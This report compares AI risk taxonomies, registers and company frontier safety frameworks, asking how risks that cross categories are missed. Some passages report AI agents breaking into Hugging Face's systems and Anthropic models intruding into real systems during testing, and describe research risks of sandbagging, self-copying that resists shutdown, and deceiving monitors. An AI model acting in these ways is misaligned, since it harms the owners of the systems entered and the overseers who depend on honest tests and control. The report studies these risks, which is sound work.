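# AI risks that domain checklists miss: risk lists compared with incidents that crossed their categories

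## How AI risks are sorted into lists, and how a risk can be missed

Artificial intelligence (AI) can cause harm in very different ways. A fraudster can use it to copy a voice, and a hospital's diagnostic program can misread a scan without anyone intending harm. Companies, governments and researchers therefore sort AI risks into categories, such as cyberattack, bias, job loss or loss of control (an AI system acting outside human direction in a way people cannot readily stop), and assess each category separately. This makes a large subject manageable, but they can miss a risk that belongs to several categories or to none.

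A *risk taxonomy* sorts risks into named categories, and taxonomies differ in what they sort by. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) describes a widely used one from the AI company DeepMind, with six groups that include misinformation and malicious use. It also describes one by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who sorts risks by cause, based on whether a human or an AI was responsible, whether the harm was intended, and whether it arose before or after release. A chatbot's false medical advice would count as misinformation under DeepMind's scheme and as an unintended failure of an AI after release under Yampolskiy's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses three categories (misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks) and warns that they overlap and do not cover everything.

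A *risk register* is a list of risks kept by an organisation or government, usually with a likelihood, an impact and an owner for each. NIST, the American standards agency, gives guidance on likelihood and impact in *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025), where ERM stands for enterprise risk management. A companion volume (NIST, 2025) explains how entries in cybersecurity registers can feed into a single register for the whole enterprise.

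Institutions divide AI risk into categories because nobody can manage it as a whole. A narrower entry, such as "criminals use cloned voices to order payments", can have an owner (the payments department), a test (a staged fake call) and a score. The score is often likelihood multiplied by cost. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh multiplies a 1% chance of wrong medical advice by an average liability claim of $500,000 to get an expected cost of $5,000 per consultation. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) argues that sound numerical assessment of AI risk is impossible without a taxonomy. It also describes how sorting can go wrong. In a "model inversion" attack, someone reconstructs private training data from a model's behaviour. This is technically a privacy breach, but the financial losses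 come from fines and a damaged reputation, and purely technical assessments often miss that link.

JPMorgan Chase ran into a similar difficulty in its annual report for 2025, published in February 2026. The report sorts the bank's risks under twelve headings, from credit and liquidity to conduct and country. Raman Jones (2026), in *AI won’t stay in its risk category*, reported that this was the first time the bank had listed AI as a separate risk factor. JPMorgan put it under the existing "Strategic" heading, between competition and climate change, although much of the passage on AI has little to do with strategy. The passage covers biased output and mistaken transactions, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) accessing data they should not, AI-assisted cyberattacks, conflicting national laws, faster rivals, customers' own AI agents coming between them and the bank, and employees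 losing skills by relying too much on AI. Elsewhere, the report lists cyberattacks under "Operational", conflicting laws under "Legal and Regulatory", and the shortage of skilled workers under "People".

A year earlier JPMorgan Chase had no such entry under "Strategic". AI came up in passing under "Reputation", as a source of biased or misleading output, and under "People", as a cause of displaced jobs. So the new entry mostly gathered and expanded concerns that the bank already had. An earlier interview with its chief risk officer, *JP Morgan's CRO on the bank's six buckets of risk*, was introduced with the claim that the bank "has a place for" everything from loan losses to electromagnetic pulses. It is hard to tell whether the new entry for AI is adequate. The bank warns investors that any factor could hurt it alone or "combined with other factors". But the two-page summary that opens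 the risk chapter still does not mention AI, and risk entries of this type, which are written for investors, don't state how likely a risk is or who is responsible for it.

### Accidents, misuse and structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe raised the same problem in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). AI risks were then usually sorted into two groups: misuse, where a person applies AI to a harmful end, and accidents, where a system behaves in a way its makers did not intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that both groups direct attention, and therefore remedies, to the last step before the harm, meaning the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. They added *structural risk*, in which technology and its competitive environment push people towards dangerous choices, though the technology can work exactly as designed. They asked whether the danger would fall much if one person or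 one system behaved differently. If it would not, they held, it is more useful to ask how the situation became so dangerous than what triggered the harm.

Their main example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than competitors' cars. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. An entry for "vision failure" in a risk register would have led to spending on better cameras, which would not have saved the victim.

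The Uber crash may not need a third category. In the online debate under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. If "accident" can include bad management, the Uber crash is an accident. It is also a weak example by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's own question, because one decision to leave the brake on might well have prevented it. Nuclear deterrence is their stronger example. AI that could track hidden missiles and submarines might lead a state to fear losing its power to retaliate, and so to strike first in a crisis. That pressure could arise without any AI weapon, and no single engineer or user could remove it.

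Naming structural risk has not settled how to address it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists it as one of four areas, beside misuse, misalignment (the AI knowingly acts against its developer's intent) and mistakes. The paper calls structural risk a much bigger category in which each risk often needs its own approach. It focuses its strategy on misuse and misalignment, but says some of that work should also help with structural risk. One argument for these priorities is that the structural risks of agents were still "mostly theoretical" in March 2026, according to *How are AI agents used?*, a study of 177,000 software tools for AI agents.

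### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

Kasirzadeh's paper instead distinguishes two ways AI might cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers. A *decisive* catastrophe results from one abrupt event. In the usual scenario, a single superintelligent system pursues a badly chosen goal and takes control of computers, factories and energy supplies faster than anyone can respond. In an *accumulative* catastrophe, many smaller disruptions from many AI systems weaken society's ability to recover, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

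Kasirzadeh imagines the year 2040. Fabricated media have ruined public debate, household devices are easy to hack, surveillance has eroded trust in government, and automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments busy with their own emergencies cannot organise a common response. The order of events matters because the attack strikes countries that have already lost most of their means of coping.

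Ordinary taxonomies include each of the earlier harms, usually under "social" or "ethical" risk. Specialists in catastrophic risk use different lists and methods. Kasirzadeh calls this the "risk fragmentation problem," in which danger can build up unnoticed in the blind spots between separate frameworks.

One serious objection to the paper's argument is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic supports the claim that trouble spreads fast, but it is weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, since it caused no such collapse. Another serious objection is that nobody can track so many small effects. Kasirzadeh agrees that the complexity is real and calls for better monitoring, but leaves it to other work to find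 the critical thresholds. The paper therefore describes a possible route to catastrophe without giving its probability. Neither objection undermines the more modest point that harms which each look tolerable when listed separately can add up to a harm the list doesn't include.

### Five kinds of gap

Saying that a list missed a risk can mean several things, which call for different fixes. The five names below are working labels for this report's comparisons, not established terms. The examples are invented, and all concern one hospital.

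| Kind of gap | What is wrong | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing entry | No category describes the risk. | The hospital's register has lines for fire, flood and data theft, but none for a chatbot that tells patients the wrong dose. |
| Scope gap | The list's definition of its subject excludes the risk. | The safety team reviews "medical devices", and the chatbot counts as office software. |
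| Threshold gap | Each harm is too small or too slow to qualify, although the total is large. | A scheduling program costs each of 40,000 patients nine minutes, 6,000 hours in all, and no single delay counts as an incident. |
| Ownership gap | The risk is known but divided among teams or agencies, none of which holds the whole. | The computer department checks that the chatbot runs, the pharmacy checks its drug data, and nobody checks what patients then swallow. |
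| Interaction gap | Each part is on the list, but the harm comes from their combination. | The register lists power cuts and faulty software updates, but not an update that stops the backup generator from starting in a power cut. |

Adding a line to the register would fix a missing entry but not an ownership gap, where everyone already knows about the risk and the hospital needs someone with authority over all of it. Real cases often show more than one gap. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes systems assembled from several companies' AI agents, in which every component complies with the rules but the way they behave together causes trouble, which is an interaction gap. These systems also have an ownership gap, because responsibility is spread over several providers and some agents join only while the system is running, after the official check. Lorica's *The model may not be your biggest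 risk* (2026) finds serious AI risks inside a single firm in what a system has permission to do, where its data came from and how it presents its answers, and remarks that each "lands on a different desk".

### Cascade, common cause and accumulation

Harms can also be connected in different ways. In a *cascade*, one harm or failure causes another of a different kind, as when a cyberattack causes a blackout and the blackout causes a run on the banks. A *common cause* is one underlying fault that makes several seemingly separate systems fail together. In *accumulation*, small harms add up without needing to cause one another. In Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario, harms accumulate first and a cascade comes at the end.

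In its annual report, JPMorgan Chase describes a cascade and a common-cause failure, both outside its AI entry. Under "Operational", it warns of a cascade in which seemingly insignificant errors could "migrate to other systems" and grow. It also warns of a common cause, since the failure of an outside supplier's system would do more damage if many firms use the same one.

A risk register that rates each risk separately is especially misleading when risks share a cause, because it doesn't show how likely they are to happen together. Suppose a bank's register gives each of two payment systems a 1% chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, both systems fail together on about one day in 10,000. If both run on the same AI model, and that model causes every failure, they fail together on one day in 100, which is a hundred times as often, but the register still lists each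 system at 1%.

Connections between risks can also help risk managers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, notes that a single AI model can enable cyberattacks, produce disinformation and speed up weapons development, so one safeguard on the model may reduce all three risks. Stopping a cascade requires breaking the chain at some point, and managing accumulation requires someone to track the total. Assessors who test one capability at a time miss most of these interactions. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) warns that leaving them out can make a risk look smaller or larger than it is.

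### The test for each event

Five events serve as test cases: the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the strain that data centres put on power grids, emotional dependence on ChatGPT in 2025, the break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and the AI discoveries of late 2026 that weaken encryption. For each event, the questions are what the lists contained beforehand and whether those entries would have prompted anyone to act.

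Only documents written before the event count, because vague wording looks like a prediction once people know what happened. The second half of the test is harder to pass, since an entry must have given a particular person or body a reason to do something specific, for instance by setting a threshold or requiring a safeguard. An entry such as "misuse of technology" fails because it covers almost anything and gives nobody a task. An existing category can pass even if the damage later spread into other categories, as when a security team already had the duty and the means to stop the attack. If the owner of a clear entry ignored it, the owner is at fault, and a better taxonomy would not have helped.

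All five events were chosen because they crossed categories, so they cannot show how often risks do so. Estimating that would also require counting the AI risks that stayed within one category, where the owner dealt with them in time. Most of those would have left no incident to study.

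## The MIT AI Risk Repository: 24 kinds of risk rated one at a time

The AI Risk Repository, run by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), lists more than 1,700 risks taken from 74 published frameworks, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* Few lists are broader, so it is a good place to check whether a risk had been named before it caused harm.

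Slattery, Saeri and colleagues describe in *The AI Risk Repository* (2024) how they searched academic databases in April 2024 for papers and reports that proposed a general classification of AI risks. Together with suggestions from experts, the search produced 17,288 documents. They screened 7,945 of these with software that used their earlier choices to select which documents to show them next. They then read 91 in full and kept 43. By March 2025 they had added 22 more, for a total of 65 documents and 1,612 risks. They recorded each risk as its original authors had presented it and tried not to guess what those authors meant.

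The MIT AI Risk Repository excludes documents that cover only one industry, country, type of risk or AI tool, and documents not in English. A danger specific to hospitals or power companies would therefore appear in the repository only if a general framework mentioned it.

Merging the lists filled many gaps. Slattery and colleagues sorted the risks into 24 kinds. The most complete of the 65 documents covered 19 of them, and the average was eight. An organisation that relied on a single published framework would probably have missed several kinds of risk.

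### Sorting by cause and by domain

Slattery and colleagues could not fit the collected lists into one scheme. Some lists described how danger arises, with entries such as "Humans create dangerous AI by mistake", while others named particular faults or harms, such as "Noisy Training Data". Neither kind of entry could be grouped under the other, so the researchers made two schemes. They started from Yampolskiy's classification by cause and DeepMind's classification by type of harm, tried to sort the collected risks with each, and changed the categories where risks did not fit.

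The scheme by cause labels each risk by responsibility, intention and timing. The scheme by domain has seven domains, divided into 24 subdomains:

| Domain | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; attacks on AI systems |
| Misinformation | False information; loss of a shared reality |
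| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; cyberattacks and weapons; fraud and scams |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency |
| Socioeconomic and environmental | Power centralization; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks |

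Suppose a campaigner uses a language model to write fake news before an election. The repository classifies the cause as a human acting intentionally after the model's release, and a criminal who clones a voice to steal money gets the same three labels. Their domains differ, because the campaigner's case falls under disinformation and the criminal's under fraud. If a chatbot instead invents the same false story without being asked, voters may believe it just as readily, but the cause becomes an AI acting unintentionally and the domain changes from misuse to misinformation.

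Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that AI-generated disinformation could belong to either of those domains, and that many risks span several. They filed each of these risks under the "single most relevant category". In the classification by cause, they put risks that could arise both before and after release under "Other", together with risks whose timing was unclear in the original source. These rules keep a large database tidy, but the labels don't show when a risk fits more than one category.

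### The case for a shared vocabulary

Slattery and colleagues argue that the lack of an agreed list of AI risks already causes problems. Two papers can both warn about "privacy" and mean different harms. AI companies may publish safety plans that omit whole areas of risk, and evaluators who don't know the range of threats struggle to report on risks fully. Policymakers may need more outside help to work out what to regulate. The paper also cites a joint roadmap in which the United States and the European Union called shared terms and taxonomies "essential" for their approaches to AI risk to work together.

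Other teams have since sorted expert opinion, government documents, news articles and reported incidents into the repository's categories, and the shared headings let them compare results. But if surveys, audits and laws all adopt the same 24 headings, they could all miss a danger that falls between two categories.

### What the 272 experts rated

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* is the largest attempt to rank the 24 risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The survey included 272 experts from 37 countries and ran in three rounds from September to November 2025. Of those experts, 214 completed every round.

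For each risk they knew well, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable harm in one of eight other areas. Examples included several countries losing power and the collapse of democracy worldwide.

On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if governments and organisations added no new safeguards. Dangerous capabilities had the highest estimate at 21.5%, followed by cyberattacks and weapons at 21.0% and power centralization at 18.0%. With practical, affordable safeguards, the average estimates were still above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24.

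"Catastrophe" here covers much more than the existential catastrophes that Kasirzadeh discusses. One expert said that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost a year's work, the losses would count as catastrophic even if society as a whole benefited. Another used a threshold of $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over five years, and judged that AI-assisted scams had already passed it. The rating therefore does not distinguish a sudden disaster from ordinary losses that accumulate.

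The percentages are also opinions, and they are probably too high. Respondents specialised in AI risk and rated only their own fields, so as few as 34 people judged environmental harm. The researchers note that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher odds than forecasters with good track records do. They describe the percentages as a summary of the panel's beliefs, not as calibrated forecasts.

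The survey did not ask experts to estimate how the risks interact. According to a footnote, the chance of at least one catastrophe "was not assessed" and catastrophic outcomes are "likely correlated". The limitations section notes that some risks overlap or affect one another, but the taxonomy "forced distinct labels" on them. Yet one reason a supplement gives for choosing the taxonomy is that its categories were designed not to overlap. Slattery and colleagues had written that the domains do overlap. In an example from the survey's main text, an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

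In their written comments, experts still described links between risks. One chose three risks as the most worrying, "particularly when combined", and imagined AI companies gathering vast amounts of data and selling it to a government for surveillance. The survey could record this only as three separate choices. Another expert called multi-agent risks, which come from AI systems interacting with one another, "more a catalyst of other risks" than a risk in their own right.

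Two others handled knock-on harms in opposite ways. One gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it directly causes other harms, while the other rated lack of transparency low because its consequences belonged under other headings. Both approaches are reasonable, but a survey that allows both will count some harms twice and others only once.

### Between 10% and 85%

It is tempting to read "18 risks at 10% or more" as a forecast that some catastrophe is almost certain. Suppose, to keep the numbers simple, that each of the 18 risks has exactly a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. If the catastrophes always occur together, the chance of at least one is still only 10%. If they are independent, each has a 90% chance of not happening, and the chance that none of them happens is 0.9 multiplied by itself 18 times:

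1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 1 − 0.15 = 0.85

The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 85%. Results in between are possible. If the risks formed six independent groups of three whose members always occurred together, the chance would be 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. It could exceed 85% if one catastrophe made others less likely, for instance because governments responded by shutting down the most dangerous systems.

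The expected number of catastrophes is 1.8 in each of these cases (18 times 10%). If the risks are independent, a government should prepare for perhaps one or two separate emergencies. If they always occur together, it will most likely face none, but it has a one-in-ten chance of facing all 18 at once, when help from unaffected agencies or countries would be hardest to find. The experts' ratings are consistent with both possibilities.

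The definitions also overlap, so one catastrophe may be counted under two headings. The experts' figures were 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for cyberattacks and weapons. If these describe independent disasters, the chance of at least one is about 38%. If every disaster in the second group also belongs to the first, it is 21.5%. The survey's supplement, for example, prints the same comment about criminals using AI tools to find weaknesses and personalise attacks under three headings (attacks on AI systems, cyberattacks and weapons, and fraud), so one crime wave could have raised all three ratings.

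The footnote's warning about correlation is easy to miss. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for general readers, puts the 18-of-24 result first among its findings and omits the warning. Narrowing the range would require estimates of how the risks affect one another, which some of the methods described later are meant to produce.

### Who should act, and what governments write about

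The survey also asked who should deal with each risk. For nearly all 24, experts gave the highest responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI, and they rated governments, regulators and standards bodies about as highly. The ratings are a defensible view of who has power over AI, but they do little to divide up the work because they make each of these groups highly responsible for almost every risk. The researchers recognise the danger that responsibility shared among many becomes "responsibility held by none", which is an ownership gap.

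Government documents give some idea of which risks officials have taken up. The MIT AI Risk Initiative used a language model to check about 1,000 governance documents against the 24 subdomains. The documents came from AGORA, a collection maintained by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre. The subdomains covered most often were attacks on AI systems, governance failure, lack of robustness, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. Those covered least often were AI welfare, multi-agent risks, devaluation of human effort, power centralization and environmental harm.

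Two of those neglected subjects, power centralization and environmental harm, ranked high with the experts, who gave each a better than 10% chance of catastrophe even with practical safeguards. The lack of attention to multi-agent risks matters because this is the only subdomain whose definition mentions "cascading failures", although only those among AI systems. A chain of failures that runs from an AI system to a power grid and then to a bank would not clearly belong there.

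Low coverage does not prove that governments ignore a risk. Competition law may address concentrated power, and energy or planning law may address data centres, without appearing in a collection of AI policies. Most of the documents are American, and many are proposals that never became law. The language model sometimes counted a document as covering a risk merely because the document used governance vocabulary, which may help explain why governance failure ranks so high. The results are better evidence of what AI policy writers discuss than of what governments control.

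### Developers, researchers and recorded incidents

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* compares the risks developers expect with events that have happened. Its researchers collected 461,181 "model cards", short documents that each describe an AI model, from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections contained nothing substantial, usually because the developer had left the standard template unfilled. The rest contained 37,401 mentions of risks, which the researchers reduced to 2,863 distinct risks by removing repeats.

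They then used a language model to sort the developers' risks into the repository's seven domains, and did the same with 869 events from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm or failed. For researchers' concerns, they used the repository itself, which then held 967 risks. The table uses shares from the repository's larger 2025 version, which differ from the earlier shares by at most about two percentage points where both are available.

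| Domain | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | 15% | 27% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 37% | 26% | 24% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 16% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 4% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental | under 2% | 19% | 4% |
| Human-computer interaction | under 1% | 7% | 2% |

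Developers wrote mostly about bias and technical faults, which together account for about half of the recorded incidents. They rarely mentioned misuse, although fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of incidents. The developers' figures count repeated text every time it appears, and 96% of the risk sections were exact duplicates. If a thousand people copied one model's warning about bias, it counted a thousand times. These figures therefore show what model cards contain, which may differ from what their developers worry about.

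The risks researchers identify differ most from recorded incidents in social and environmental harm, which makes up 19% of those risks and 4% of incidents. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* explains this gap by arguing that such harms take longer to appear, are harder to trace and are less likely to reach the news. News coverage matters because the AI Incident Database draws on media reports, 4,406 of them for the 869 incidents.

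The news does cover these subjects. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, sorted news articles from six countries into the same seven domains and found that social and environmental risks were the most common. The low incident count is probably due more to the fact that articles about falling wages or rising electricity use describe trends, while incident databases record specific events. Harms that build up slowly can be prominent in the news and almost absent from incident databases, which is a threshold gap.

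### Incidents with several harms

A single event can also cause several kinds of harm. The AI Incident Database groups all media reports about one event into one incident, so a widely covered event still counts once. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* classified the incidents by running each description through the language model three times and keeping any category that came up at least twice. An incident could therefore keep more than one category. But the study reports only each domain's share of the total, and those shares add up to 100%, so they don't show how many incidents belonged to two or more domains.

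To check their method, the researchers had the language model sort the repository's own risks, and it chose the same domain as the human reviewers 83% of the time. They found that many of the mismatches were not really errors, because the risk fitted both domains. One risk was that AI-generated content could spread false information, discrimination and privacy leaks. The human reviewers had filed it under discrimination and the language model under misinformation, so neither classification recorded the privacy leaks.

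The remaining 17% does not measure how many risks cross categories. Some of the mismatches were probably mistakes, and a risk that spans three domains counts as a match if the reviewer and the language model happen to choose the same one. The figure also covers risks that researchers wrote about, not events that happened. The share of real incidents that cross categories remains unknown. To find it, coders would have to record every domain that an incident touched and publish the overlaps.

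## AI companies' safety frameworks: what they track and what they leave out

A *frontier safety framework* is an AI company's published policy on which severe dangers it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a danger threshold. It should bind at least the company that writes it, whereas the AI Risk Repository obliges nobody to act. These frameworks list far fewer dangers than the repository, which has 24 kinds of risk. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has three *tracked categories*, dangers for which it sets thresholds and requires safeguards.

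OpenAI has two frameworks. Its *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, is the company's own policy, while its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers how it complies with laws on advanced AI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* reached version 3.4 in July 2026. Google DeepMind published the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. Companies can also voluntarily follow the European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

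| Danger | OpenAI, own policy (April 2025) | OpenAI, for regulators (May 2026) | Anthropic (July 2026) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) | EU code (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Three risk tiers | Two thresholds | Covered | Covered |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research only | Listed, still under research | No threshold | Covered | Covered |
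| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Three risk tiers | No threshold | Covered | Covered |
| AI speeding up AI research | Tracked | Under loss of control | Threshold | Covered | Under loss of control |
| AI evading human control | Research only | Three risk tiers, mostly exploratory | Threshold for sabotage | Covered, exploratory | Covered |
| Manipulation | Removed | Listed, no tiers | No threshold | Covered | Covered |

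The lists agree on biological and chemical weapons and differ most on manipulation. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, although it found that its own models had broken into real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Its threshold for misaligned AI covers sabotage that raises the odds of a later global catastrophe, and most break-ins would fall well short of that. The company says its usage rules address other risks and separate documents address its legal duties.

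None of the five lists has a separate heading for job loss, discrimination or environmental harm. Power centralization has no heading either, though the 272 experts gave it the third-highest chance of causing a catastrophe. Anthropic comes closest to covering it, since the company tracks automated research partly because fast progress could upset the global balance of power.

### From a test result to a decision

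For each tracked category, OpenAI writes a threat model, an account of how a capability could lead to severe harm, and sets two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and Critical if it opens an unprecedented one. In biology, a High model gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. A Critical model lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent, or creates a biological threat from start to finish without human help.

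OpenAI first runs automated tests, which in biology cover five stages of making a weapon, from the initial idea to releasing it. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, which can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, clear it, or ask for a deeper study that may involve outside experts or laboratory work. A model that reaches the High threshold needs sufficient safeguards before OpenAI releases it, and one that reaches Critical needs them even during development. The panel makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

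A tracked category therefore has a test, a responsible body and a prescribed response, which most entries in a research catalogue lack. It is less clear how firmly the response binds OpenAI. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online review, found the 2025 version better organised than its predecessor, but objected that it generally doesn't state how certain OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model above "medium risk". Under the new version, OpenAI can release a model rated High once it judges the safeguards sufficient. Some experts praised the revision's clearer categories, while others, including the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, voiced concerns.

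The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

### The five criteria

OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria. The table simplifies each one and gives an example of what it would exclude. The examples are inferences from the criteria's wording and don't come from OpenAI.

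| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | What it filters out |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can trace a path from the AI capability to severe harm. | Dangers that nobody has worked out yet |
| Measurable | Tests can closely track the potential for that harm. | Harms that depend mainly on how society reacts, such as falling trust in news |
| Severe | The harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. | A biased hiring tool that rejects a few hundred applicants |
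| Net new | The tools of 2021 could not produce the same outcome at that scale, at that cost or for that attacker. | Harm that people can do just as cheaply and widely without advanced AI |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly put it right. | Slow harm that someone could still repair |

A danger has to meet all five criteria. Suppose pupils use an AI model to make fake sexual images of their classmates. The path to harm is obvious, and a tester can easily check whether a model will produce such images. They are also much quicker and cheaper to make than they were in 2021, so they could count as net new. But even if the practice spread to thousands of schools, it would almost certainly fail the severity criterion, because no single case comes near thousands of deaths or grave injuries.

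A long-standing threat can meet OpenAI's "net new" criterion if AI changes who can carry it out or how often. Cyberattacks are decades old, but OpenAI can track them because AI may let less skilled attackers carry them out, or let experts carry out many more.

Requiring that risks be measurable can exclude even very grave ones. In 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons from its main list to a research list, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information. It also cited physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material. These barriers are a good reason to think the risk is smaller, but the need for classified information only explains why OpenAI cannot measure it.

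The last criterion matters most for slow harms. It leaves out harm that builds up gradually if someone could still repair it, which relies on the questionable assumption that someone will remain able to. In Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario, the disruptions themselves weaken the ability to repair harm. An assessor who checks one harm at a time, and assumes each time that governments and companies are working well, would find every one of them remediable.

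### Dangers under research

OpenAI keeps a second list of *research categories*, for capabilities that might contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet the criteria. There are five:

- long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction;
- sandbagging, which means performing worse in a test than in real use;
- autonomous replication and adaptation, in which an AI copies itself, resists shutdown and acquires resources;
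- undermining safeguards, for instance by deceiving the people or other models that monitor it;
- nuclear and radiological capabilities.

OpenAI promises to develop threat models and tests for these risks, and to publish summaries of its findings where feasible. Some of them already affect its decisions. If a model sandbags, meaning that it underperforms on purpose, OpenAI must either find a way around the problem or assume a cautious upper limit for the model's real ability. The sandbagging entry therefore covers a link between risks, since sandbagging could make test results in every tracked category look reassuring.

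OpenAI also links cybersecurity to other risks. In 2025 it warned that a model that could hack well and act alone for long periods might get past the company's own technical controls, which "could compromise OpenAI's ability to track and mitigate all other risks". OpenAI therefore requires safeguards against misalignment before it widely uses a model rated High for cybersecurity inside the company. The warning came more than a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and makes it harder to argue that company frameworks ignore interactions between risks.

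The definition of autonomous replication, however, covers only severe harm that an AI causes "without also utilizing capabilities tracked in other Tracked Categories", though dangers from different categories could easily occur together. An AI that spreads by hacking into other computers would presumably count under cybersecurity instead. This avoids counting the same danger twice, and the cybersecurity tests may well catch such a model. But those tests measure how well a model can attack, so they may understate the danger of one that is only moderately good at hacking but can also copy itself and resist shutdown.

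### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

Persuasion was one of four tracked categories in the first version of OpenAI's framework, published in December 2023. The category covered the risk that a model could change what people believe or do. In the 2025 version, persuasion is neither a tracked category nor a research category.

OpenAI's reasons were that many of the problems around persuasion "require solutions at a systemic or societal level" and that persuasion does not fit the framework's criteria, which are built around its definition of severe harm. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through the Model Spec (its published rules for how models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. It also said it would keep studying how its models persuade and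 relate to people, including the effects on emotional well-being.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called the removal of persuasion the big change that was "definitely not okay". Mowshowitz considered its inclusion one of the best features of the 2023 framework, and other companies' frameworks lacked it at the time. He agreed that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society but said this doesn't excuse OpenAI from acting. The 2023 framework's highest level for persuasion described a model that could get almost anyone to act against their own interests. If OpenAI built such a model, the company would be the first to know and the only one able to withhold it.

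OpenAI's argument about society is weak because OpenAI tracks biological weapons, even though preparing for a pandemic also takes governments and hospitals. Under the framework, if a model reaches the Critical level in biology, OpenAI must halt development and contribute to better public policy and pandemic preparedness.

The argument about severity is better. It is hard to show that persuasion by a chatbot could cause thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses, and harder to design a test that predicts it. This could justify taking persuasion off the main list, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI left it off the research list, which is for dangers that don't yet meet the criteria. Under the measures that replaced the category, investigators can ban accounts that run influence operations, but no persuasion test result now requires OpenAI to add safeguards before releasing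 a model.

### The search for unknown dangers

The 2023 framework also committed OpenAI to keep searching for "unknown unknowns", categories of catastrophic risk that nobody had yet identified. The 2025 framework has no such process. Under it, OpenAI will decide what to track through a "holistic risk assessment" that draws on its own research and outside experts, and will review the tracked categories periodically or when it learns something significant.

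OpenAI explained its revision of the framework by referring to stronger models, more frequent releases, more competitors and greater experience, but didn't discuss the change. Mowshowitz warned readers not to rely on the framework's list of changes, because it was incomplete.

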